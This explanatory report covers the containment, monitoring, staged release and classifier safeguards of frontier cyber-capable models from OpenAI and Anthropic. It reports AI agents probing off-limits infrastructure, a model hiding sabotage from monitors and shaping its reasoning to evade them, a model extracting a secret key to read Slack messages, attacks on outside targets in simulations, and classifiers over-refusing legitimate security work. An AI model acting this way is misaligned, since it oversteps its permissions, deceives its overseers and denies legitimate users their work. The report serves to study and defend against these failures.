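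The 30-minute rule addresses what went wrong on 27 June, when staff saw an alert and let the test continue. Now the run stops unless staff can show that the alert is mistaken. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes, so an agent might have about an hour before anyone stops it. An hour would have been fast enough in July, when the first leak from Hugging Face's servers came about 19 hours after its credentials were shared. It may be too slow for a quicker attack. Anthropic's new classifier for its own tests blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person.

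Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol. When OpenAI told the models to write their reasoning in a particular way, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases and Sol in 16.1%, for reasoning of similar length. A model with that much control over its reasoning could leave out what a monitor looks for. When told to carry out sabotage and hide it, Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors. In some cases, just knowing about a monitor was enough for Astra to try to evade it. Monitors given both its actions and its reasoning detected sabotage much more reliably than those given only its reasoning.

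### The claim about production safeguards

OpenAI had run the July tests without the safeguards that protect its public products. Citing retrospective testing, it wrote on 1 September that these safeguards, as they stood at the time, "would have prevented the Hugging Face incident".

For some of that testing, OpenAI gave records of the incident to its auto-review system, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen. It found that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. In a new test modelled on the incident, the instructions and harness from OpenAI's products made attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. OpenAI also reported that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in. But it had improved its monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for, so this result isn't evidence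 of how good its safeguards were in July.

The evidence shows that the safeguards could recognise this attack, but it is weaker evidence that they would have stopped it. Agents in a recording cannot respond to being blocked, and the real ones kept looking for other routes. As a rough illustration, a hundredfold reduction would leave seven of the 700 attackers, and it took only one agent to start the message board. METR did not check OpenAI's claims. The safeguards would probably have made the attack smaller, but the evidence is too weak to say they would have "prevented" it.

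Keeping all of them on would have distorted the scores. But a monitor that only watches for agents leaving the test would not have, so OpenAI could have used one in July.

### Tests before internal use

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported researchers' warning after the incident that better security controls alone would not prevent another. The experimental model had learned some of its behaviour in training. OpenAI later found that, during one of the training runs used to produce it, agents increasingly probed off-limits infrastructure and shared data with one another without permission, and some were rewarded for it.

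Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model on 80 sets of tasks with flaws that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It had misbehaved less before this training. A developer can therefore reduce the danger by fixing its training tasks, and should check for this behavior before giving a model to its staff.

Astra models now have to pass alignment tests before OpenAI's staff can use them. They then go through a restricted period before the company makes them widely available internally as coding agents. The restricted period limits the damage from problems the tests missed. The system card's section on internal use doesn't give a pass mark for the tests or the length of the restricted period.

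OpenAI also replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks to estimate how Astra would behave. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret key and used the key to read Slack messages. Such misbehaviour is rare, but a company whose staff run many thousands of these tasks should expect it.

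To test whether Astra would repeat what happened in July, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed a tempting, off-limits system next to the authorised target. Without active safeguards on either model, Sol tried to get into the off-limits system in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page published two days later, gives 48.2% for Sol and again zero for Astra.

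The test closely resembles an incident that OpenAI was already training its models not to repeat, so Astra's result of zero may not carry over to other situations. Astra's reasoning also often considered whether the task was impossible on purpose, and a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

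The UK AISI got a less reassuring result with a different simulation, in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. OpenAI's system card reports that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. Astra often reasoned that the environment might be simulated, so it might be more careful on the real internet. But Mythos 5 had also reasoned, wrongly, that it was in a simulation. When the UK AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. That supports Anthropic's advice to state the limits as instructions, although doing so did not prevent every attack.

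## Deciding who gets the model first

A developer whose model can break into hardened software can keep it in-house, give it to selected defenders, or release it to everyone with safeguards. If the developer keeps it in-house, thieves can't use it to attack the clinics' appointment software, but the company that makes the software can't use it to find the missing check either. With a general release, that company can use the model, but so can any thief who gets past the safeguards. A release to selected defenders is meant to give them a head start, which works only if they fix what they find and nobody else gets hold of the model.

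Withholding a model doesn't stop other people from building a similar one. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI-driven attacks are inevitable, because an attacker who can cheaply try thousands of targets profits even if most attempts fail. The paper calls for defenders to master offensive AI in controlled settings before attackers do. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a similar reason for sharing Mythos Preview with defenders. It expected such capabilities to spread soon, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely.

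### The argument for a head start

The argument for giving defenders the model first is that they can use it to find previously unknown flaws, maintainers can write, test and publish fixes, and users can install them before attackers get a model of similar strength. Attackers would then have little left to exploit.

Suppose the appointment company gets the model in April and discovers the missing check the same day. It publishes a patch two weeks later, and every clinic has installed it by the end of July. Thieves who get a similar model in August are too late to use the flaw, but if they get one in May, they can steal records from any clinic that hasn't updated. They can also compare the patched version with the old one to find the flaw. If the company never writes the patch, getting the model early doesn't protect the clinics, however quickly the model found the flaw.

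Finding security flaws now takes less time than fixing them. Anthropic wrote in May that progress depends on how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch what AI finds. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design fixes.

A head start may do the most good when the people who find the flaws can also fix them. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. By 22 May, maintainers of open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse, had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, according to dashboard figures quoted on the security mailing list of Openwall (2026). Anthropic's explanation is that the companies were fixing their own code, while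 open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The comparison is rough, because the two groups of flaws may differ in severity.

### How Anthropic chose its partners

Anthropic's tests had shown a jump in the ability to build exploits. Willison quotes a test that used flaws in the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic planned to develop stronger safeguards and try them out on a less dangerous model before releasing any model of this class to the public.

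Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders through Project Glasswing. It named eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, as well as $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

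On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the project would add about 150 organisations in over 15 countries. The company chose organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attackers compromised it. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many were vendors whose software other organisations and governments rely on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model.

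In the same announcement, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. Seven days later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards. By then, the first partners had had Mythos Preview for 63 days.

Restricted access continued alongside the public version. In October, Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic had merged Glasswing with its verification programme for security professionals. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic offers the latest Mythos model to organisations that have passed this vetting.

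### What the partners and Anthropic found

According to Anthropic, after a month the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs networks for other companies' websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it found in version 148 with Opus 4.6.

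Mozilla's result is the most useful of these because it counts fixes. For most partners, outsiders have only Anthropic's totals. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the project's results, points out that Anthropic's public record leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and patch quietly.

That record covers a separate effort, in which Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had found 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Human reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but agreed that only 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical.

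By 2 November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 candidates they had reviewed, or 94.2%. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix, perhaps because attackers can't normally reach the faulty code, so a maintainer would find fewer than 94 of every 100 reports useful. The rate excludes the more than 31,000 candidates that no firm had reviewed.

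### How many flaws maintainers fixed

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of its open-source findings. Its figures for May and November show how few candidates become patches.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

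On 9 November, the security firm VulnCheck published a much harsher assessment, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which drew on the ledger where Anthropic lists individual findings. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) in Infosecurity Magazine. Anthropic had not replied to the magazine when the article was published.

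KIberblick traced the difference between 217 and 629 to two ways of counting. The lower number is the number of ledger entries marked "fixed". The higher one includes every reported flaw that maintainers have since patched, whether or not they answered Anthropic. If both are accurate, roughly 400 of VulnCheck's 4,866 already have a patch. The higher number is the better measure of how many flaws maintainers have patched, but neither measures how many users have installed the patches.

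VulnCheck also unfairly compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, calling the result "a staggering failure". Those findings include any crash or suspected flaw that Claude has produced, and maintainers can't fix what nobody has reported to them. The fair comparison is with reported flaws, of which maintainers had patched only about one in eight. Some of the reports were recent, but Anthropic had written in May that it expected "many more patches to land soon", since most reports were then early in their 90-day window. By November, some serious flaws had passed that deadline without public disclosure.

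The trend over the autumn was poor too. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added 4,613 findings to the ledger and marked only 15 more as fixed. The number of duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,650. Anthropic defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of its own findings, so the rise is evidence of untidy records but shows little about how often outsiders discover the same flaws. VulnCheck, however, took it as a bad sign that other people were finding flaws still waiting in the queue.

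### When reports outrun maintainers

Under the usual convention for coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw gives the maintainer 90 days to fix it before publishing it. If a patch comes out sooner, the finder waits about 45 more days before publishing details, so that users have time to install it. The deadline gives maintainers a reason to hurry. The arrangement works as long as nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime and maintainers can keep up with the reports.

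They are now getting far more of them. By 9 November, VulnCheck had counted 93,450 entries published in 2026 in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of vulnerabilities. By mid-November the year's total had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). Epoch AI, which examined disclosures from 21 notable organisations, considers it almost certain that easier discovery explains some of the increase. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

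VulnCheck could attribute only 442 of the year's CVE entries, about 0.5%, to Anthropic, so most maintainers would still have a backlog if Anthropic stopped reporting. Unlike Microsoft, a volunteer who maintains a small library can't pay people to write 1,400 fixes in a month.

Candidate flaws also wait for review before maintainers hear about them. For each one, an outside firm has to reproduce the flaw, judge its severity and write a report. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) stated that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Some confirmed flaws wait too, because the firms and Anthropic lack the capacity to report them.

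The new service, OSS Scanner, skips the human review and sends the model's reports directly to maintainers who sign up. They get the reports sooner but have to check them themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

The case of curl, a data-transfer program, shows how much work that can be. In May, its maintainer Daniel Stenberg spent hours on five Mythos Preview findings labelled as confirmed and ended up with one low-severity flaw. In November, he reported on 34 findings from a later batch of 45. He had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity, while nine still awaited assessment. VulnCheck doubts the 94.2% rate because of the later results. But it also links that batch to OSS Scanner, and the rate applies only to findings that outside firms have reviewed.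 The curl results are therefore better evidence of how useful that review was than of a problem with the rate.

KIberblick reports that since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues, because it receives so many reports from all sources. The project no longer keeps these flaws secret while it works on them. This leaves more effort for serious flaws, but it also lets attackers learn about the others before they are fixed.

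In response, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts its 90-day disclosure deadline to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for all others, starting with flaws reported in January 2027. After a patch appears, Anthropic will wait 30 days before publishing the full technical details. The company explains that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so it may no longer stay secret for 90 days. For serious flaws that are already overdue, Anthropic is giving maintainers another 30 days before it publishes them.

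Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* makes the deadlines somewhat flexible. A maintainer who is making progress can get 14 more days, and Anthropic tries to agree on a sustainable pace before sending many reports to one project. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting have a seven-day deadline.

If attackers are likely to find a flaw within weeks, keeping it secret for 90 days mostly stops users from learning about it, so there is a good case for a shorter deadline. But Anthropic gives no figure for how often others rediscover the flaws it finds, and a shorter deadline doesn't give volunteers more time to fix them. If the appointment company missed its 30-day deadline, publishing the flaw would warn the clinics, which could take the system offline, but it would also show thieves how to read the records.

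Faster patching would be a better remedy, and many Glasswing partners already use the model to write patches. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study by the software company 1Password, suggests that this needs close supervision. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six complex, high-impact flaws. Few of the patches closed every known way to exploit the flaw without introducing errors in how the program behaved. The models often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. The six flaws were chosen to be difficult, so they don't represent the whole backlog, and newer models may do better. But a patch that only looks complete is dangerous because people stop worrying about the flaw.

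### A model of how long to wait

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker to study how long defenders should have a new model to themselves. The game lasts 48 one-week rounds. The developer moves first and chooses how many weeks the defender has the model before the attacker gets it too. The developer can choose zero weeks, which is a public release, or withhold the model from both sides for the whole game.

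The defender and the attacker then compete over one to three flaws, and each player takes one action a week. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and release it. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or can wait for the patch and work backwards from it. Except for releasing a finished patch, each attempt succeeds with a probability that depends on the player's AI model, and a failed attempt loses the player a week.

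An attacker with a working exploit can use it every week. Each use does one unit of damage, reduced by the share of users who have installed the patch. This share grows by about 11 percentage points a week, so a released patch protects everyone after nine weeks. Landolt and colleagues based this rate on the 63 days that software companies take, on average, to remedy a flaw.

The paper's estimates for Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, show how the race works. With Mythos Preview, the attacker has a 31% chance each week of finding the flaw and then a 26% chance each week of building the exploit, so the two steps take an average of 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 weeks. The table gives the corresponding averages for a single flaw, excluding exploits derived from the patch.

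| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender releases a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Everyone | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving everyone the new model speeds up both attackers and defenders, but the attacker's lead grows from 1.5 to 3.1 weeks because the defender has more steps to complete. The patch comes first only when the defender has the new model and the attacker doesn't.

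Waiting also has a cost, since the public goes without a useful product and the developer without the revenue. The game subtracts a fixed amount for each week of delay:

developer's payoff = defender's welfare − (cost per week × weeks withheld from the attacker)

With two flaws and a loss of 0.05 units for each week of delay, the best delay is 24 weeks, or 168 days. The total loss from the delay is 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 units, and the defender is 3.48 units better off than under a public release. With one flaw, the best delay is 12 weeks.

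The number of weeks is not very reliable, because nobody knows how harmful a week of delay is compared with a week of attacks. Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and picked one for which the best window was neither zero nor the maximum. They acknowledge that the length of the window depends on this choice.

The weekly success rates are also uncertain. Landolt and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.1 estimate them by playing five security experts who read benchmark results and system cards. To test how much the estimates mattered, they drew new rates at random based on the spread of the five experts' answers, 150 times for each of four successive model releases. Early access for defenders came out best in 80–95% of the draws. But because one model played all five experts, they probably share its mistakes, so the true uncertainty is larger than the spread of their answers.

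The basic result, that defenders gain from going first, is more credible because it depends mainly on the defender having more steps to complete. Of the five success rates in the game, those for writing and testing patches most affected the defender's welfare, which is consistent with Glasswing's experience that patching is the bottleneck.

But the game doesn't settle the choice Anthropic faced in June. In the game, a public release gives the attacker the new model's full capabilities, whereas Fable 5 came with safeguards. The game also has no rival developers, but Anthropic had only a short lead over its rivals. If attackers can get a similar model elsewhere, including one with downloadable weights, the first developer gains little by waiting the full 168 days.

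### Large firms and publicity

Glasswing's launch partners were mostly very large companies, and estimating how many million people an attack could affect also favours large companies. The maker of the clinics' appointment software would have had little chance of getting early access. Anthropic acknowledged in June that sectors including power, water and healthcare "weren't well represented" in the first group.

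There is good reason to start with large vendors, because a fix in a widely used operating system also protects the clinics, and a large vendor has staff to write it. But no partner was going to look for the missing check in the appointment software. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, and in the meantime it offers scanning products that run on its public models. Small companies can reasonably accept that for a few months, but the delay becomes harder to defend if attackers get models as strong as the restricted one while small companies are still waiting.

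Other critics suspect that Project Glasswing is a marketing exercise. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) called it "a fantastic PR move". He denied that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models, and objected that Anthropic withholds the details and asks people to trust it. VulnCheck has a similar suspicion, and adds that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. KIberblick notes that VulnCheck has its own commercial interest because it sells vulnerability data.

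Schneier's doubt about how well the model finds flaws is reasonable. Ho's review left the same question open, and Mozilla may have found more flaws partly because it searched harder. But the model's skill at exploiting flaws was reason enough for caution while so many known flaws remained unpatched. The low number of attacks doesn't show that the danger was exaggerated, because we would expect few attacks if maintainers fix flaws before anyone publishes them.

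Anthropic can't publish the missing details of unpatched flaws without helping attackers. As a partial substitute, it publishes a ledger with a hash for each finding. The hash is a short code computed from the full description, and it would change if anyone altered the description. Once the details come out, anyone can recompute the code and check that Anthropic hasn't rewritten them. Until then, outsiders can't tell from the code whether the flaw is real or serious.

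## Building safeguards into the public version

Claude Fable 5 differs from Claude Mythos 5 only in its safeguards, which have to detect a few dangerous requests among a huge number of ordinary ones, using little more than the conversation. A thief and the appointment company's tester may type the same words, so the developer has to decide whether it would rather risk helping the thief or refusing the tester.

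### The path of a request

Suppose the tester asks a public model for a script that collects other patients' records. One layer of defence is the model's own training, in which its developer included examples of requests it should refuse, some of them disguised. This layer needs no extra software, but a user can sometimes get past it with the right wording or a convincing story.

Developers therefore add classifiers, which are separate models that judge whether a request, an answer or the model's internal activity is harmful. A fast topic classifier checks only whether the conversation concerns a sensitive subject such as hacking. It has to use little compute because it runs on every conversation.

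An activation classifier, also called a probe, reads the numbers that the main model computes internally while it processes text. The developer trains the probe to recognise patterns in these numbers that tend to appear when the model is working on an exploit. The main model has already computed the numbers, so reading them takes little extra computation. Unusual wording may also be less likely to get past a probe, since the model has to interpret the request before it can help. The patterns differ from model to model, so OpenAI trains its activation classifiers separately for each one.

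When a fast classifier flags something, a slower, more capable model reads the conversation and decides whether it breaks the developer's rules. If it does, the system either blocks the answer or falls back to a weaker model. The tester might get an error message, a script from an older model, or a polite refusal from that model.

### Where Anthropic drew the line

The classifiers need rules about what to flag. Anthropic sorts security work into four categories, which the table applies to the appointment software.

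| Category | Example | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Encrypting a clinic's records and demanding a ransom | Block it |
| High-risk dual use | Writing a script that exploits the missing check | Block it |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding the missing check, if other available models could find it too | Allow many such requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Adding the check once the company knows it is missing | Allow it, apart from occasional mistakes |

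Professional testers do high-risk dual-use work every day, but Anthropic is blocking the whole category until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows are legitimate.

The line between the two dual-use categories is harder to apply. Anthropic wants to let Fable 5 find only the flaws that other widely available models can find. But nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone finds it, and the line moves whenever a competitor releases a better model.

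Anthropic also had the classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin and says it was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. With a wide margin, the classifiers miss fewer harmful requests. A jailbreak (a technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block) may also get only slightly past the classifiers and so unlock only something harmless. The drawback is that users with harmless requests are blocked more often.

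### Fable 5's fallback to an older model

Fable 5 launched with a two-stage system for security requests. A probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a language model trained as a classifier, and the system uses both results to determine whether to block the request. To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful security conversations, rewrote them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most worried about, and added attacks generated by its own automated attackers. Most of the training data came from long tasks in which the model works with tools, because Anthropic considers these the most likely route to widespread abuse.

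On the ExploitBench benchmark, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after 27 turns on average. A run could last 300 turns, so the classifiers usually flagged it early, though not at the first message. The first steps of an exploit can look much like ordinary debugging. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards in these runs, so the result is evidence that the classifiers recognise exploit work, but it doesn't show whether they can withstand deliberate evasion.

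In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, which was then the company's next most capable public model, and the user gets a notice. The API, which software developers use to connect the model to their own programs, blocks flagged requests by default. It returns a reason and a category, and developers can choose to have another model answer instead. The same system covers biology, chemistry and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model).

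A fallback makes it less disruptive when a safeguard flags or blocks a harmless request (a false positive). A nurse who asks Fable 5 about a toxin still gets an answer from a good model, even if a classifier flags the question. The developer can therefore set the classifiers more strictly than it could if each false positive left the user without an answer.

Handing requests to a weaker model works only if that model is safe enough to receive them. With safeguards off, Opus 4.8 completed 40% of the ExploitBench steps, compared with 78% for Mythos 5. But Opus 4.8 was already on sale to the public, with its own safeguards, so an attacker gains nothing new when Fable 5 hands a request to it. Anthropic therefore concludes that Fable 5 gives attackers no advantage over Opus 4.8, which is fair as long as the classifiers catch the request.

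### Astra's pause and its stricter treatment of some accounts

OpenAI scans all conversations with GPT-6 Astra in two tiers. Fast topic classifiers, some of which read activations, check whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity or biological and chemical risks. If any classifier flags the conversation, a model trained to reason about safety compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For users outside OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, blocked work includes large-scale searches for vulnerabilities and chaining exploits.

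For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds activation classifiers that can interrupt an answer. Language models normally send text to the user as they write it. If the model's activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines the content, then resumes or blocks the rest. This briefly delays some harmless answers, but it keeps an attacker from receiving most of an exploit before the check finishes.

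Fable 5's response depends on the request, but Astra's also depends on the account. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary for accounts it rates as higher risk. Under this boundary, Astra refuses most of the dual-use work it normally allows. OpenAI also lets its monitors use more context for these users.

This helps against a user who splits an attack into requests that each look harmless. The thief could ask for a program that counts through web addresses on Monday and one that saves pages on Tuesday. But the behaviour that makes an account look risky, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits, is also part of an honest tester's job. OpenAI calls enforcement by account "a coarse tool" and may invite such users to apply for vetted access.

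Astra has a separate monitor for harm the user didn't ask for, similar to the one OpenAI uses internally. It can pause or end a conversation when Astra seems to be exceeding its instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data without permission. Astra may do some damage before that happens. The monitor also doesn't cover every way of connecting to the model. On one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, it can alert a customer to certain requests but can't link them into a single record or pause the conversation automatically.

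Anthropic's fallback is gentler on ordinary users because a mistakenly flagged request still gets an answer. OpenAI uses account history, which provides information that a single conversation can't. Determining which system makes fewer mistakes would require testing both on the same requests.

### Why most flags are wrong

Even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000,000 sessions are harmful. A fast filter catches 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 4% of the others. A slower check then examines every flagged session, confirming 95% of the harmful ones and, by mistake, 1% of the harmless ones.

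| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 999,900 | – |
| Flagged by the fast filter | 99 | 39,996 | 1 in 405 |
| Blocked after the slow check | 94 | 400 | 19% |

The filter is wrong about only 4% of the harmless sessions, but there are so many of them that its false alarms swamp the 99 correct flags:

99 / (99 + 39,996) = 99 / 40,095 = 1/405

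The slow check removes most of the false alarms:

94.05 / (94.05 + 399.96) = 19%

The slow check reads only about 4% of the traffic, so developers can use a more capable model for it. But adding it lets a few more harmful sessions through. The filter misses one and the slow check releases about five more, for a total of about six. Even with the slow check, four out of five blocked users have done nothing wrong.

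The calculation assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently, so the slow check's 1% error rate is the same for sessions the filter flagged as for any others. The rate is probably higher for flagged sessions, because many of them involve programmers and defenders discussing security, which is hard for any classifier to judge. If the slow check wrongly confirmed 10% of them, it would block about 4,000 harmless sessions, and only 2.3% of blocks would be correct.

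Shared mistakes cause a different problem when either of two layers can stop a request. Suppose the model's training makes it refuse nine out of ten harmful requests. If its failures are independent of the classifiers' failures, fewer than one of the six remaining harmful sessions succeeds on average. A jailbreak that gets past both the model and the classifiers could let all six through. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers so that the layers are less likely to fail together.

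Base rates are also a reason to be stricter with some accounts. If a group of risky accounts had 1,000 sessions and 10 were harmful, the same fast filter would flag about 10 harmful sessions and 40 harmless ones, so one flag in five would be right, instead of one in 405. OpenAI can refuse more often in such a group while turning away fewer innocent people for each attacker it stops. The benefit depends on how well its risk ratings identify the risky accounts.

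### The cost to legitimate users

Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, or fewer than 50,000 in a million. Near that limit, if harmful sessions were as rare as in the invented example, at most about one fallback in 500 would involve a harmful session, even if the classifiers caught them all. The rate may also vary widely between users. Someone who uses the model to write letters may never see a fallback, while a biologist or a security tester may see them all day.

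Anthropic expected this, and its head of product management, Dianne Penn, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*). Willison (2026) pointed out on launch day, in *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5*, that the safeguards triggered often enough that Anthropic had added new ways of handling them to the API. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

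Security researchers complained that simple code analysis set off the filters, according to the French article *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*. They blamed keyword filters. Anthropic describes a system that reads the model's activations instead, but if the probe reacts to the subject of security, users whose harmless requests are flagged would see much the same behavior.

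Benchmarks can measure part of how much safeguards reduce a model's usefulness. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved it from second place to 94th. The test includes biology and chemistry, and Fable 5 initially refused to answer most of those questions itself.

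The effect was much smaller on Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and 17.6% of those that went to Opus 4.8, for a combined 22.0%. These figures imply that the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks and lowered the model's overall score by less than one percentage point. That drop is only an estimate, because the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others, but it shows how much a fallback can reduce the loss.

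Astra's standard safeguards most hinder people who need working exploits for defence. In OpenAI's tests with those safeguards on, the model completed only 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, the kind of script the appointment company's tester wanted, and 7.4% of tasks that involved playing the attacker in an authorised test. Vetted defenders get a version that completes far more of both kinds of task.

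Making a model refuse dangerous requests more reliably can also make it refuse more harmless ones. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, OpenAI raised the score for safe answers to the most dangerous biology requests from 0.943 to 0.998, while the score for not refusing harmless biology requests fell from 0.989 to 0.978. Astra therefore mishandles far fewer dangerous requests but refuses about twice as many harmless ones. This is worthwhile for questions about weapons, but harmless questions are much more common, so the extra refusals affect many more people.

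### The hidden limits on AI development

Anthropic worried that Fable 5 would help other companies build powerful AI systems without adequate safeguards, so it restricted the model's help with the most advanced AI development, such as building the systems that train large language models. Users were told when Fable 5's other safeguards took effect, but Anthropic disclosed in a paragraph of the 319-page system card that they would not be told about this one. The model would keep answering, but less well.

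*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the original wording. Under it, Anthropic could apply the limits by altering the user's prompt, pushing the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, or using a slightly retrained version of the model. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Critics objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that they included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the secrecy "appalling". In his commentary on the release, Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, however, he accepts that Anthropic has the right to impose the visible filters and is consistent in doing so, though they can frustrate users. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought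 the "secret sabotage" would strengthen the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies.

Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible within 48 hours. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune. Flagged requests now go to an Opus model, as they do for the other restricted subjects.

Hiding a safeguard makes it harder for attackers to notice that an attempt has failed and try another, but users who don't know that an answer is deliberately weak may rely on it. If Anthropic had hidden its cyber safeguards in the same way, the appointment company might have asked whether its code was secure, received a deliberately poor review and concluded that nothing was wrong. The harm would also extend beyond the small share of traffic affected, because users couldn't tell which answers had been weakened and would have to doubt every disappointing one.

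Visibility didn't resolve every objection. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic still used its best model for its own frontier research while restricting everyone else's. That remains true after the change, and the dispute is more about who should be allowed to build advanced AI than about how to design a classifier.

### What later releases changed

Anthropic at first made the cyber safeguards stricter. Before Fable 5 returned from its suspension, the company added a classifier to block a reported bypass and warned that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

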